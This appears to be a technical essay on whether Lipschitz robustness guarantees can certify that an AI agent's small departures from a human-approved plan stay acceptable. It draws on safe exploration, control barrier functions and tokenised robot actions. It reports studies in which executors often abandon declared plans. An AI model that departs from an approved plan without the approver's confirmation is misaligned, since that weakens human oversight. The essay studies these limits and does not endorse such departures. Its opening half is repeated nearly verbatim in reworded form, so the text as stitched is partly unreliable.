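# Why discrete software and social actions of AI agents lack the continuity that robustness guarantees need

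## The guarantee that a small change to an approved action is safe

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running commands, editing files, moving money or sending messages. Many agents work from a plan, a sequence of actions that a model proposes and a person or supervising program approves. An executor, often another copy of the model, then carries out the plan. In this setting, a robustness guarantee is a guarantee that an unapproved action will have an acceptable result if it is close enough to an approved one. Engineers routinely use such guarantees when they control machines. Whether software agents can have them depends on what "close" means and how quickly acceptability changes as an action gets further from the approved one.

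A guarantee is needed when an approved plan goes wrong partway through. Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a project meeting and approves a plan with three actions: read the team's calendars, book a room, and send the invitations. The agent reads the calendars but then finds that the room is taken. It can stop and ask her, or it can shift the meeting by twenty minutes or book the room next door and carry on. Her advance approval is of little use if the agent stops at every problem. But carrying on is fine only as long as she would have approved the changed step, and she isn't there to confirm that.

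Obstacles like this are common. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents that plan first and act afterwards, lists network errors, unexpected responses and early findings that undercut later steps. It proposes a "re-planner", an extra model call after each step that can keep the plan or write a new one. The Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting models to tools, does much the same for a single step by returning a tool's error message to the model so that it can "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". The specification also recommends that a person always be able to see a tool call's inputs beforehand and refuse the call. On a strict reading, every retry with new inputs is a new call for that person to review, and a robustness guarantee would save them that work.

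Executors also often depart from their plans with little cause. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, then gave each plan to a generic executor that picks one step at a time. A run counted as faithful if every step that the checker could score appeared in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The abstract reports that 22 to 45 percent of runs were faithful on three of four benchmarks, but a table in the paper lists 12 percent for one model on a set of software bugs. Long plans were followed least often. On one web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39 percent of its plans of four or five steps and 6 percent of those with more than ten. Nobody had approved these plans, and departing from one isn't necessarily harmful, but the results give an approver reason to doubt that an executor will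 do exactly what a plan lists.

### From a tool call to a score

The booking step might look like this:

`book_room(room="B-204", date="2026-11-12", start="14:00", minutes=60)`

The whole line, with its values filled in, is an action, and the values are its arguments. Its effect is what it changes in the world. Here, the project team gets room B-204 for an hour, and nobody else can have it. The call is "typed", meaning that the tool declares in advance what kind of value each argument takes, so the booking system can reject a malformed request before running it. But as Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, arguments can be valid and still mean the wrong thing. For example, a booking for two in the morning would pass the check because it is well formed.

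So approval has to concern the action's effect. The approval score V(a) measures how acceptable the effect of action a is to whoever approves it. The approver accepts a when V(a) ≥ τ, where τ is the approval threshold. The margin, m = V(a) − τ, is how far the score is above the threshold.

In practice, the manager presses a button, and nobody writes V down. The guarantee still requires the value of V, because the executor can learn from a yes only which side of the threshold an action is on, not how far it is from the threshold. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with built-in robustness bounds, makes a similar point about classifiers. A classifier's label jumps when the input crosses a boundary, but the score that determines the label can vary smoothly.

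Two more quantities complete the set. The distance d(a, b) is a non-negative number that says how different two actions are. The Lipschitz constant L, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is the most that the score can change per unit of distance:

|V(a) − V(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b) for all actions a and b.

### The derivation

Let a be the approved action and a′ the altered one that the executor would like to carry out instead.

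1. The approved action has margin m, so V(a) = τ + m.
2. The score falls by at most L per unit of distance, so V(a′) ≥ τ + m − L · d(a, a′).
3. If d(a, a′) ≤ m/L, the loss is at most m, and therefore V(a′) ≥ τ.

The number m/L is the certified radius. Every action within that distance of the approved action a clears the threshold, including actions that neither the approver nor the executor has considered.

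For the meeting, suppose that the manager's score for the 14:00 booking is 0.9, that her threshold is 0.6, and that each minute's shift in the start time lowers the score by at most 0.01. The margin is 0.3, so the radius is 30 minutes. A 14:20 start scores at least 0.7, so the executor can book it without asking. This guarantee depends on the bound of 0.01 per minute being correct. If one engineer has to leave for a train at 15:00, a ten-minute delay might lose the only person who can answer the main question. The score could then fall by more than 0.1, which would make the bound false.

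Researchers in several fields have long used this argument. In image recognition, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gave a radius of margin / (√2 · L), within which no disturbance of the input can change a network's answer. The √2 is needed because the winning score can fall while a rival's rises. An approval score is compared with a fixed threshold, so its radius doesn't need that factor.

The closest precedent for the executor's problem is SafeOpt, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) for choosing among treatments or robot settings when a bad trial does harm. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in patients recovering from injury. SafeOpt starts from a few decisions already known to be safe, a score f and a safety threshold h. It certifies a new decision x if some known-safe decision x′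 satisfies f(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h. With τ for h and V for f, this is the second and third lines above. If f(x′) is known only to within ε, SafeOpt also subtracts ε from the left side. An executor that is unsure of the approver's score should do the same, which shrinks the radius to (m − ε)/L.

The set of decisions in SafeOpt is finite. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies the same inequality to a finite grid of locations that a simulated planetary rover can visit. The three lines do not require a continuum of actions, so the fact that software actions are discrete does not by itself refute the guarantee, though it leaves open how useful the guarantee is.

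After SafeOpt certifies a new decision, it tries it, measures the score there, and certifies further decisions from that point, so its safe set grows. An executor that acts without asking cannot simply do the same, because it gets no new score from the approver. If it moves from a to a′ and then from a′ to a″, it has to compare the distance from a to a″ with m/L, because a is still the only action with a known score. The second move uses up more of the margin only if it leads further from a. Two twenty-minute shifts in the same direction put the meeting at 14:40, ten minutes outside the radius, even though each shift looks small on its own.

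### What the guarantee needs

The distance d between two actions must be computable before the executor acts. If d were defined by comparing the two outcomes, the score would vary smoothly almost by definition, but d could not be computed until after the booking. Differences between start times can be measured in minutes, but rooms have no such unit. "B-204" and "B-205" differ by one character, and the second might seat only four people. Defining a distance for whole actions also requires deciding how much a change of room counts relative to a change of time, and how far booking a room is from, say, arranging a video call instead.

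The guarantee also requires knowing the bound L, which is hard to find. Brau and colleagues note that nearly every standard feed-forward network has a Lipschitz constant, except those with layers that use attention, the mechanism at the core of language models. They add that the constant's value is unknown after training. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid bound, but it is usually so large that the radius is tiny.

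One cannot always find L by experiment, either. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that estimating L means trying inputs, and where safety is strict, those trials must already be safe. An agent could avoid the danger by asking the manager to score imaginary bookings. But that takes up her attention, and it gives only a lower bound on L, while the guarantee needs an upper bound. L is at least as large as the steepest drop among the bookings she scored, but there could be a steeper drop among those she did not.

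Some methods don't use L but make another assumption instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses a bound on a mathematical norm of the score function, which also limits how fast the function can vary. A method needs some such assumption to infer anything about an untried input from its neighbours.

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function. They used a slightly cautious value of L but guessed the width of the uncertainty band around the score, using a rule of thumb common in practice. The algorithm tried an unsafe input in 2,862 runs. I see no reason why guessing L would be safer, since the safe set depends on L just as directly as on the width.

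## The guarantee that a small change to an approved action is safe

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, moving money or sending messages. Many agents work from a plan, a sequence of actions that a model proposes and a person or a supervising program approves. An executor, often the same model, then carries out the plan. A robustness guarantee for such an agent would ensure that an unapproved action has an acceptable result if it is close enough to an approved one. Engineers who control machines often rely on guarantees like this. Whether software agents can have them depends on what "close" means and on how fast acceptability changes as the action moves away from the approved one.

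This guarantee matters when a step of an approved plan fails. Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a project meeting and approves a plan with three actions: read the team's calendars, book a room, and send the invitations. When the agent tries to book the room, it is already taken. The agent can stop and ask her, or it can move the meeting by twenty minutes or book the room next door and carry on. If it stops at every problem, approving the plan in advance saves her little effort. If it carries on, the result is fine as long as she would have approved the changed step, but the agent has to judge that without her.

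Such obstacles are common. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents that plan first and act afterwards, lists network errors, unexpected responses and early findings that undermine later steps. It proposes a "re-planner", an extra model call after each step that can keep the plan or write a new one. The Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting models to tools, allows something similar within a single step. A tool's error message goes back to the model so that the model can "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". The specification also recommends that a person always be able to see a tool call's inputs beforehand and refuse the call. On a strict reading, that person must be able to review every retry with new inputs as a new call, and a robustness guarantee would make this extra review unnecessary.

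Executors also often depart from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and gave each plan to a generic executor that picks one step at a time. A run counted as faithful if every step the checker could score appeared in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. The abstract reports that 22 to 45 percent of runs were faithful on three of four benchmarks, though the paper's own table shows 12 percent for one model on a set of software bugs. Runs with long plans were the least faithful. On one web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39 percent of its plans with four or five steps and 6 percent of those with more than ten. Nobody had approved these plans, and departing from one isn't necessarily harmful. Still, the results give an approver reason to doubt that an executor will do exactly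 what the plan lists.

### From a tool call to a score

The booking step might look like this:

`book_room(room="B-204", date="2026-11-12", start="14:00", minutes=60)`

The whole line, with its values filled in, is an action. The values are its arguments. Its effect is what it changes in the world. In this case, the project team has room B-204 for an hour and nobody else can book it. A call in this form is "typed", meaning that the tool declares in advance what kind of value each argument takes, so the booking system can reject a malformed request before running it. This check covers only the form of the request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that arguments can be valid and still mean the wrong thing, as in a well-formed booking for two in the morning.

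So approval has to concern the action's effect. The approval score V(a) measures how acceptable the effect of action a is to the approver, who accepts a when V(a) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed threshold. The margin m = V(a) − τ is how far the score is above the threshold.

In practice the manager presses a button, and nobody writes V down. The guarantee still needs its value, because the executor learns from a yes only which side of the threshold an action is on, not how far it is from the threshold. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with built-in robustness bounds, makes the same point about classifiers. A classifier's label jumps when the input crosses a boundary, but the score behind the label can vary smoothly.

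Two more quantities complete the set. The distance d(a, b) is a non-negative number that says how different two actions are. The Lipschitz constant L, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is the most that the score can change per unit of distance:

|V(a) − V(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b) for all actions a and b.

### The derivation

Let a be the approved action and a′ the altered one that the executor would like to carry out instead.

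1. The approved action has margin m, so V(a) = τ + m.
2. The score falls by at most L per unit of distance, so V(a′) ≥ τ + m − L · d(a, a′).
3. If d(a, a′) ≤ m/L, the loss is at most m, and therefore V(a′) ≥ τ.

The certified radius is m/L. Every action within that distance of action a clears the threshold, including actions that neither the approver nor the executor has considered.

Suppose the manager's score for the two o'clock meeting is 0.9, her threshold is 0.6, and each minute's shift in the start time lowers the score by at most 0.01. The margin is 0.3, so the radius is 30 minutes. A start at 14:20 scores at least 0.7, and the executor can book it without asking. This guarantee depends on the 0.01 bound being correct. If the purpose of the meeting is to take a call that a client will place at exactly two, a five-minute shift misses the call, so the bound is wrong.

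*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) made the same argument for image recognition. It showed that a network's answer cannot change if the input changes by less than the margin divided by √2 · L. The formula includes √2 because the winning score can fall while another score rises. An approval score is compared with a fixed threshold, so the √2 is not needed.

The closest precedent for the executor's problem is SafeOpt, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015). It chooses among treatments or robot settings when a bad trial does real harm, and one application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. SafeOpt starts with a few decisions known to be safe, a score f and a safety threshold h. It certifies a new decision x whenever some known-safe decision x′ satisfies f(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h, which is the condition derived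 above with V for f and τ for h. If measurement determines f(x′) only to within ε, SafeOpt subtracts ε as well. An executor that is unsure of the approver's score should do the same, which shrinks the radius to (m − ε)/L.

The set of decisions in SafeOpt is finite. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, apply the same inequality to a finite grid of locations that a planetary rover might visit. The three lines do not require a continuum of actions, so the discreteness of software actions does not by itself refute the guarantee, though it may affect how useful the guarantee is.

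SafeOpt expands its safe set by trying a newly certified decision, measuring its score, and certifying further decisions from there. An executor that acts without asking cannot do the same, because it gets no new score from the approver. If it moves from a to a′ and then to a″, a remains the only action with a known score, so the distance from a to a″ must be checked against m/L. Only moves that lead further from a use up more of the margin. Two twenty-minute shifts in the same direction put the meeting at 14:40, ten minutes outside the radius, although each shift alone would be within it.

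### What the guarantee needs

The distance d must be computable before the executor acts. It would be easy to define d by comparing the two outcomes, and the score might then vary very smoothly, but d would be known only after the booking. Minutes can measure the distance between start times, but rooms have no such unit. The names "B-204" and "B-205" differ by one character, yet the second room might seat only four people. A distance for whole actions must also set how much a change of room counts relative to a change of time, and how far booking a room is from arranging a video call.

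The guarantee also requires knowing the Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has one (attention layers, which language models use, are the exception), but that its value is unknown after training. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is typically so large that the guaranteed radius is small.

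Experiments do not always help to estimate L. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that estimating L means trying inputs, and where safety is strict, those trials must already be safe. An agent could avoid the danger by asking the manager to score imaginary bookings, but this would take up her attention and give only a lower bound on L, when the guarantee needs an upper bound. The steepest drop among the bookings she scored shows that L is at least that large, but there could be a steeper drop among the bookings she did not score.

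Some methods replace L with another assumption. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses a bound on a mathematical norm of the score function, which also limits how fast the function can vary.

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often SafeOpt can fail when one of its parameters is guessed. They ran it 10,000 times on a test function, using a slightly cautious value of L but setting the width of the uncertainty band around the score by a common rule of thumb. The algorithm broke the safety constraint in 2,862 runs. Guessing L would be no safer than guessing the width, because the certified set depends just as directly on L.

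Even with a sound distance and a sound L, the radius has to be large enough to contain the changes that an executor would want to make. A radius of thirty minutes is enough if the room is free at 14:20, but not if it is taken until 16:00. If the manager's score could have fallen by 0.3 a minute, the radius would have been one minute. The certificate would still have been valid, but useless in practice because no booking system offers slots that close together. A bound that holds only near the approved action can give a larger radius than one that must hold everywhere. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026), a paper on steadier machine control, separates global from local constants for this reason. If a local L holds out to distance r, the certified radius is the smaller of r and m/L.

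A useful L provides graceful degradation, meaning that a small change to the action lowers its acceptability only a little. Even if the executor overshoots the radius by an amount e, the score ends up at most L · e below the threshold. A meeting at 14:40 scores at least 0.5 against the required 0.6, which is disappointing but probably not disastrous.

If the original approval was a mistake, the guarantee extends that mistake to nearby actions. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a classifier's output is stable, not that it is correct. When the classifier is confidently wrong, the certificate shows only that it stays wrong for nearby inputs. If the manager overlooked that 12 November is a company holiday, every start time within half an hour of two o'clock is wrong for the same reason.

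### Choosing the same action, and getting an acceptable effect

"Robustness" can mean two things. Robustness of choice means that the agent chooses the same action when its input changes slightly, for instance when the manager words her request differently. Robustness of effect, the subject of the derivation above, means that a slightly different action has an acceptable effect.

Both have a Lipschitz form, which makes them easy to confuse. Kwak and Hwang constrain how a controller chooses its actions. They want the actions to change by at most K times the change in the state the controller observes, because jitter wears out the hardware. *ReplayLens* (2026) gives a margin version for an agent that picks the highest-scoring action. The pick cannot change while its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest change the disturbance can make to any one score.

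*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for an action's effect, which is that the next state of the world changes by at most a constant times the combined change in the current state and the action. The condition includes the current state because the world can change between approval and execution, and an unaltered booking can then have a different effect. Extending the bound to the approval score requires a second constant, which limits how fast the approver's opinion changes as the resulting state changes. The product of the two constants is a valid L.

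Neither kind of robustness implies the other. An agent may book B-204 for two o'clock however the manager phrases the request, and the room next door may still be too small. Another agent may pick a different room every time, all of them suitable. If a disturbance of size δ enters at the input, the action moves by at most K · δ and the score by at most L · K · δ. A steady agent therefore gives some protection if the action stays exactly the same, but otherwise the protection depends on L. Steadiness doesn't help an executor that finds the room taken, because it intends to change the action and has to predict what the changed action will do.

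## Why small changes are often safe in physical control

For a machine, physics often makes this prediction easy. A car's speed determines how fast its position changes, and the force on the car determines how fast its speed changes. Equations that relate a quantity to its own rate of change are called differential equations, and their solutions don't jump from one value to another. A car that slows from 20 metres per second to 10 has to pass through every speed in between, and this takes time because its brakes have limited force.

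The effects of a small change in a command build up over time. If a car brakes at 5.9 m/s² when the approved command was 6 m/s², after one second it is going 0.1 m/s faster than planned and has travelled 5 cm further. After two seconds it has travelled 20 cm further. A slightly different command gives a slightly different path, at least for a while. Kwak and Hwang note that engineers commonly assume this smoothness when they design controllers, and that a smooth system always has a finite Lipschitz constant in the neighbourhood of any state.

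### A stopping car

Consider a driver travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) who sees an obstacle 60 m ahead. She takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At speed v, the car covers v metres during the reaction time and v²/12 metres while braking, so the stopping distance is

s(v) = v + v²/12.

At 20 m/s this is 20 + 400/12 = 53.3 m, which leaves 6.7 m to spare.

In the guarantee's terms, the approved action is driving at 20 m/s, and the score V is the distance left when the car stops, 60 − s(v). The threshold τ is zero, the margin m is 6.7 m, and the distance d between two actions is their difference in speed. The slope of s(v) is 1 + v/6, which rises from 4.33 at 20 m/s to 4.67 at 22 m/s, so between those speeds each extra metre per second adds at most 4.67 m to the stopping distance. Dividing 6.7 by 4.67 gives a certified radius of about 1.4 m/s, so any speed up to about 21.4 m/s is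 safe.

A direct calculation confirms this. At 21.4 m/s the car needs 21.4 + 457.96/12 = 59.6 m to stop, which leaves 40 cm before the obstacle. The true limit, where s(v) = 60, is just under 21.5 m/s, so the guaranteed safe speed is less than 0.1 m/s below it.

The guarantee depends on the braking figure. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 20 + 400/10 = 60 m, which uses up the whole margin even with no change in speed.

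### Turning a yes-or-no question into a distance

A score of 1 for "no collision" and 0 for "collision" would stay at 1 up to the limit and then drop to 0. No finite L could bound that drop, because two speeds on either side of the limit can be arbitrarily close together. The remaining distance avoids this problem because it falls gradually as speed increases, reaching zero at exactly the speed where the car starts to hit the obstacle.

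The remaining distance gives a usable guarantee, but the speed at which the car hits the obstacle does not, even though the physics is equally smooth in both cases. Impact speed is zero at every safe starting speed, so it doesn't show how close the car is to the limit. Just past the limit, it grows like a square root, which is steeper there than any fixed L allows. A car that starts at 21.6 m/s, only about 0.1 m/s too fast, hits the obstacle at 2.4 m/s, and one that starts at 22 m/s hits it at 5.3 m/s.

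Engineers use the same idea for requirements more complicated than avoiding one obstacle. They often write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The traditional reading of a formula gives only a yes or a no. Donzé and Maler (2010) point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that this treats a path that barely breaks a limit the same as one that breaks it by a wide margin, which makes it a poor fit for noisy physical systems.

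In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) replaced the yes-or-no verdict on whether a path meets a requirement with a signed distance. The distance between two paths is the widest gap between them at any moment. A path that meets the requirement gets a positive score equal to its distance from the nearest paths that break it, and a path that breaks the requirement gets a negative score whose size is its distance from the nearest paths that meet it. Any other path within less than this distance of the original therefore gets the same verdict. In effect, L is 1 and the size of the score is the certified radius.

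It is usually impractical to work out the full set of paths that meet a requirement, so Fainekos and Pappas also gave a way to build a score from the parts of the formula:

- Each basic condition gets its own signed distance.
- "And" and "always" take the smallest of the scores they combine.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the largest.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

For example, a car might have to always stay at least 2 m from the vehicle ahead and come within 5 m of a stop line in the next ten seconds. If the smallest gap on its planned path is 3.5 m, the first condition scores 1.5. If it gets within 1 m of the line, the second scores 4. The score for the whole requirement is the lower of the two, 1.5. As long as the vehicle ahead moves as expected, the car can stray from its planned path by anything less than 1.5 m and still meet both conditions.

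The score built this way never overstates the true distance, but it can understate it. In one of the paper's examples, the true distance is 2 and the computed score is 1; in another, the score is 0 even though every possible path meets the requirement. A low score may therefore result from an awkwardly written formula even when the machine is not in danger.

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that this kind of score is Lipschitz if all its basic conditions are. This holds because taking a minimum or maximum never magnifies a change. If no input changes by more than 10 cm, neither does the result. However, combining conditions that jump would not generally remove the jumps.

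To use the score, an engineer has to show that disturbances push the machine no more than some distance δ from its planned path, and that the planned path scores more than δ. The bound δ comes from physics. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses this type of bound for networked systems, where each actual path stays within a known set around a nominal one.

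Donzé and Maler show that two paths can have the same score even though one meets a deadline comfortably and the other only just meets it. A car's limited speed greatly reduces this problem, since a delay of 0.1 seconds at 20 m/s changes its position by at most 2 m. A signal that can jump, such as a switch turning on, has no such limit, so even a tiny delay can leave it in the wrong position at a critical moment. Donzé and Maler therefore add a second score, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. They note that this score unavoidably jumps when a condition becomes true or false.

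### Keeping the margin while the machine moves

A control barrier function uses a measurable margin to correct a machine's commands as it moves. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method. An engineer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The controller may then use only commands that satisfy

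dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, the margin may shrink quickly. As h gets smaller, the margin has to shrink more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. The machine therefore never leaves the safe set, provided that the model of its motion is right and a suitable command always exists.

One of their examples is a cruise control that keeps a minimum time gap to the car ahead. Here h = D − T · v, where D is the distance to that car, T is the minimum gap in seconds and v is the following car's speed. Suppose the following car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car travelling at a steady 18 m/s, and T is 1.8 seconds. Then h = 40 − 36 = 4 m. If the following car accelerates at a, h changes at a rate of −2 − 1.8a. With α(h) = h/2, the condition becomes −2 − 1.8a ≥ −2, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the distance shrinks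 to 38 m at the same speeds, h is 2 m and the car has to brake at 0.56 m/s² or more. At 36 m, h is 0 and the car has to brake at 1.1 m/s² or more, so the required braking increases gradually as the margin shrinks.

In practice, the rule often works as a filter on an ordinary controller. The filter sends the permitted command closest to the one the controller issued. If the cruise control commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the limit is zero, the filter sends zero. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16 jet.

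Brakes have a maximum force, so a car can look safe when it can no longer avoid a crash. Ames and colleagues handle this by choosing a fallback manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defining h as the smallest margin the machine would reach if it started that manoeuvre now. The 6.7 m in the stopping example is such a margin, because it measures how close the car would come to the obstacle if the driver reacted and braked.

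The method also tolerates small errors. If noise or a flaw in the model pushes the machine slightly outside the safe set, the same rule drives it back in. This works because the machine can measure its margin repeatedly, which an executor acting without its approver cannot do.

### Where physical systems jump

Contact is the most obvious exception to smoothness. Ames and colleagues describe a robot walking on stepping stones. Its foot swings smoothly through the air, but the robot's velocities change instantly when the foot hits the ground. If the foot misses the stone by a few centimetres, the robot falls.

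A measurable margin helps even here. Ames and colleagues place two imaginary circles around the foot's path and require the foot to stay inside one and outside the other, which guides it onto the stone. Although a fall is sudden, the distance from the foot to each circle changes smoothly right up to the landing, so the controller can correct the foot before it misses. In simulation, their robot used this method to cross stones with varying gaps.

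Safety is harder to guarantee with brittle materials. A glass shelf bends slightly under each added book until one more book breaks it. The shelf's strength minus its load is still a valid safety margin, and it shrinks a little with each book. But the strength depends on tiny flaws in the glass, which the shelf's owner has probably never measured. A guarantee would need a safe lower estimate of that strength.

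Software inside machines can also introduce jumps. A controller that opens a valve at a pressure of 8 bar leaves it shut at 7.99 bar. Tabuada, in *A Science of CPS Robustness*, argues that systems joining software to physical equipment are typically not robust, because a small departure from the designers' assumptions can cause a large change in behaviour. He attributes part of the problem to software specifications, which engineers often write in the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". Such a specification places no requirement on the software once the assumption fails, even slightly. He wants specifications under which a small violation of the assumption causes only a small violation of the guarantee.

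Chaotic systems have no jumps, but small differences in them grow quickly. If the gap between two nearly identical swings of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) doubles every second, a difference of 1 mm becomes about 1 m in ten seconds. Making the initial difference ten times smaller delays this by only about 3.3 seconds. Each extra second of prediction doubles L and halves the certified radius, so a guarantee that is useful over one second can be useless over a minute.

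Nuclear engineers call a sudden failure of this general kind a "cliff edge effect". The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary defines it as an instance of severely abnormal conditions that arises when a facility passes abruptly from one status to another after "a small deviation in a parameter or a small variation in an input value". For example, floodwater that stops 10 cm below the top of a flood wall may do no damage, but water 20 cm higher may flood the backup generators.

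SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists adequate margins against cliff edge effects among the lessons of the Fukushima Daiichi accident. Such a margin could be the height of the wall above the expected water level. Because the water rises gradually, the margin can support a guarantee that the site stays dry, but it can't provide graceful degradation, because the damage doesn't stay small once the water is over the wall. A small excess does less damage in the case of the stopping car, where exceeding the limit by 0.1 m/s leads to a collision at little more than walking pace.

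### Safe controllers for neighbouring tasks

The examples so far change the command and keep the task fixed. If the task changes slightly, the safe way to do it may change a lot, even in a system with no jumps. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, prove a result about this for a simple class of machines.

In their model, the machine's next state is a matrix A times its current state, plus a matrix B times the command, plus a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets how heavily to penalise different deviations from the target state. For each task, an ordinary controller gives the best average result under random disturbances, while a safe controller gives the best result under the worst disturbances of limited total size. The theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings from task to controller:

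Lip(safe) ≥ c · Lip(ordinary), where c = α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)).

The bars denote the size of a matrix, and R sets the penalty for strong commands. The number α, unrelated to the α in a barrier function, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the extremes of the matrices line up.

The factor c has no upper limit, but it can also be below one. If ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α are all 1, then c = 1/(6‖A‖), which is about 17 for ‖A‖ = 0.01 but only 0.83 for ‖A‖ = 0.2. When c is below one, the theorem no longer shows that the safe mapping is steeper. The proof also assumes that the machine settles quickly, which here means ‖A‖ below about 0.26, and that its matrices are symmetric and can be multiplied in any order. In simulations, Slutzky and colleagues found the safe mapping consistently steeper, even when these assumptions failed or c was below one.

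Safe controllers can change gradually from task to task even when c is large. When ‖A‖ is 0.01, the ordinary controller hardly depends on the task. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 0.06, so the safe controller's constant can be many times larger and still be modest.

The theorem concerns how controllers depend on tasks, not how outcomes depend on commands, so it does not affect the stopping-distance guarantee. It does give a reason not to assume that if a controller is safe for one task, a similar controller will be safe for the next. Slutzky and colleagues saw the practical effect when they trained a neural network to copy a teacher that flew a simulated quadcopter. On familiar destinations, the network's average error was below 1 whether or not the teacher avoided dangerous areas. On new destinations, the error was 145 when the teacher avoided them and 25 when it did not.

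The gap was smaller for a language model that worked in customer-management software. On new tasks, its error was 25.9 when it copied a safe teacher and 16.9 when it copied an unsafe one, while on familiar tasks the two errors were nearly equal. These figures measure how well the model copied its teacher and are not estimates of a Lipschitz constant for software actions.

### Robots that output movements as tokens

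Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several of these models output movements as tokens, the discrete units that language models use for text. So a robot can choose its outputs from a finite list, as a software agent can, and still move in a smooth physical world.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, both divide each dimension of a movement into 256 numbered bins. If one dimension covers sideways movements from −5 cm to +5 cm, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide. Choosing bin 141 instead of bin 140 moves the hand about 0.4 mm further, and choosing bin 150 moves it about 4 mm further. Differences between bin numbers correspond to physical distances, so a small change in the bin number a token represents makes only a small change in the robot's movement. Rounding to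 a bin introduces an error of up to 0.2 mm.

Not all tokens are ordered the way these bins are. If a model writes a bin number as ordinary digits, changing one digit can turn 141 into 241. Some other methods learn a codebook in which each code stands for a whole pattern of movement, and codes 17 and 18 may have nothing in common. FAST, which Physical Intelligence published in 2025, describes a short stretch of movement by its frequencies, rounds the resulting numbers, and merges common runs of them into single tokens. The runs differ in length, so replacing one token can shift all the numbers after it. Models such as Physical Intelligence's π0 avoid this problem by producing continuous movements directly.

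The guarantee can still hold when the order of the tokens is lost. Whatever the tokens look like, a program can decode them into a planned movement and measure the distance d in millimetres before the robot moves.

Decoding doesn't help when the movement itself has no intermediate values. Some grippers accept only "open" or "closed". A robot holding a glass a metre above the floor can safely move its hand by a few millimetres, but changing the gripper command from "closed" to "open" drops the glass.

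## What the guarantee is worth when actions are discrete

Many software actions are discrete, like the gripper's. No command lies halfway between deleting a folder and keeping it. The approval score can still be continuous, since continuity is easy to get when actions are discrete. A Lipschitz constant is also easy to get, but it is hard to get one small enough to be useful.

A score is continuous at an action if it barely changes among actions that are close enough. Suppose we measure the distance between two commands by the number of characters edited, so different commands are at least 1 apart. No other command is within half an edit of a given command, so the score is continuous at every command, however much it varies between them. For the same reason, every function on a discrete topological space is continuous.

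Any finite set of actions also has a Lipschitz constant. The largest ratio of score difference to distance, taken over all pairs of different actions, is a valid L, provided that d never puts two different actions at distance zero. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and different actions are at least 1 apart, L is at most 1 even when the set is infinite.

*Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) states the claim loosely. It observes that changing one token of a program or a formal proof can make it incorrect, and concludes that a yes-or-no checker is "not Lipschitz in the token space". If distance is the number of changed tokens, the checker does have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but a constant of 1 is too large to certify anything when one changed token can turn a yes into a no.

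### No certificate reaches the nearest unacceptable action

Let a be the approved action, with margin m, and let b be any action that the approver would reject.

1. The score of b is below the threshold, so V(a) − V(b) > m.
2. The Lipschitz bound says that V(a) − V(b) ≤ L · d(a, b).
3. Therefore L · d(a, b) > m, which means that m/L < d(a, b).

The certified radius is therefore smaller than the distance to every unacceptable action. This is also true with a local constant. If the constant holds far enough out to include b, the same three lines apply, and if it doesn't, the radius ends before b.

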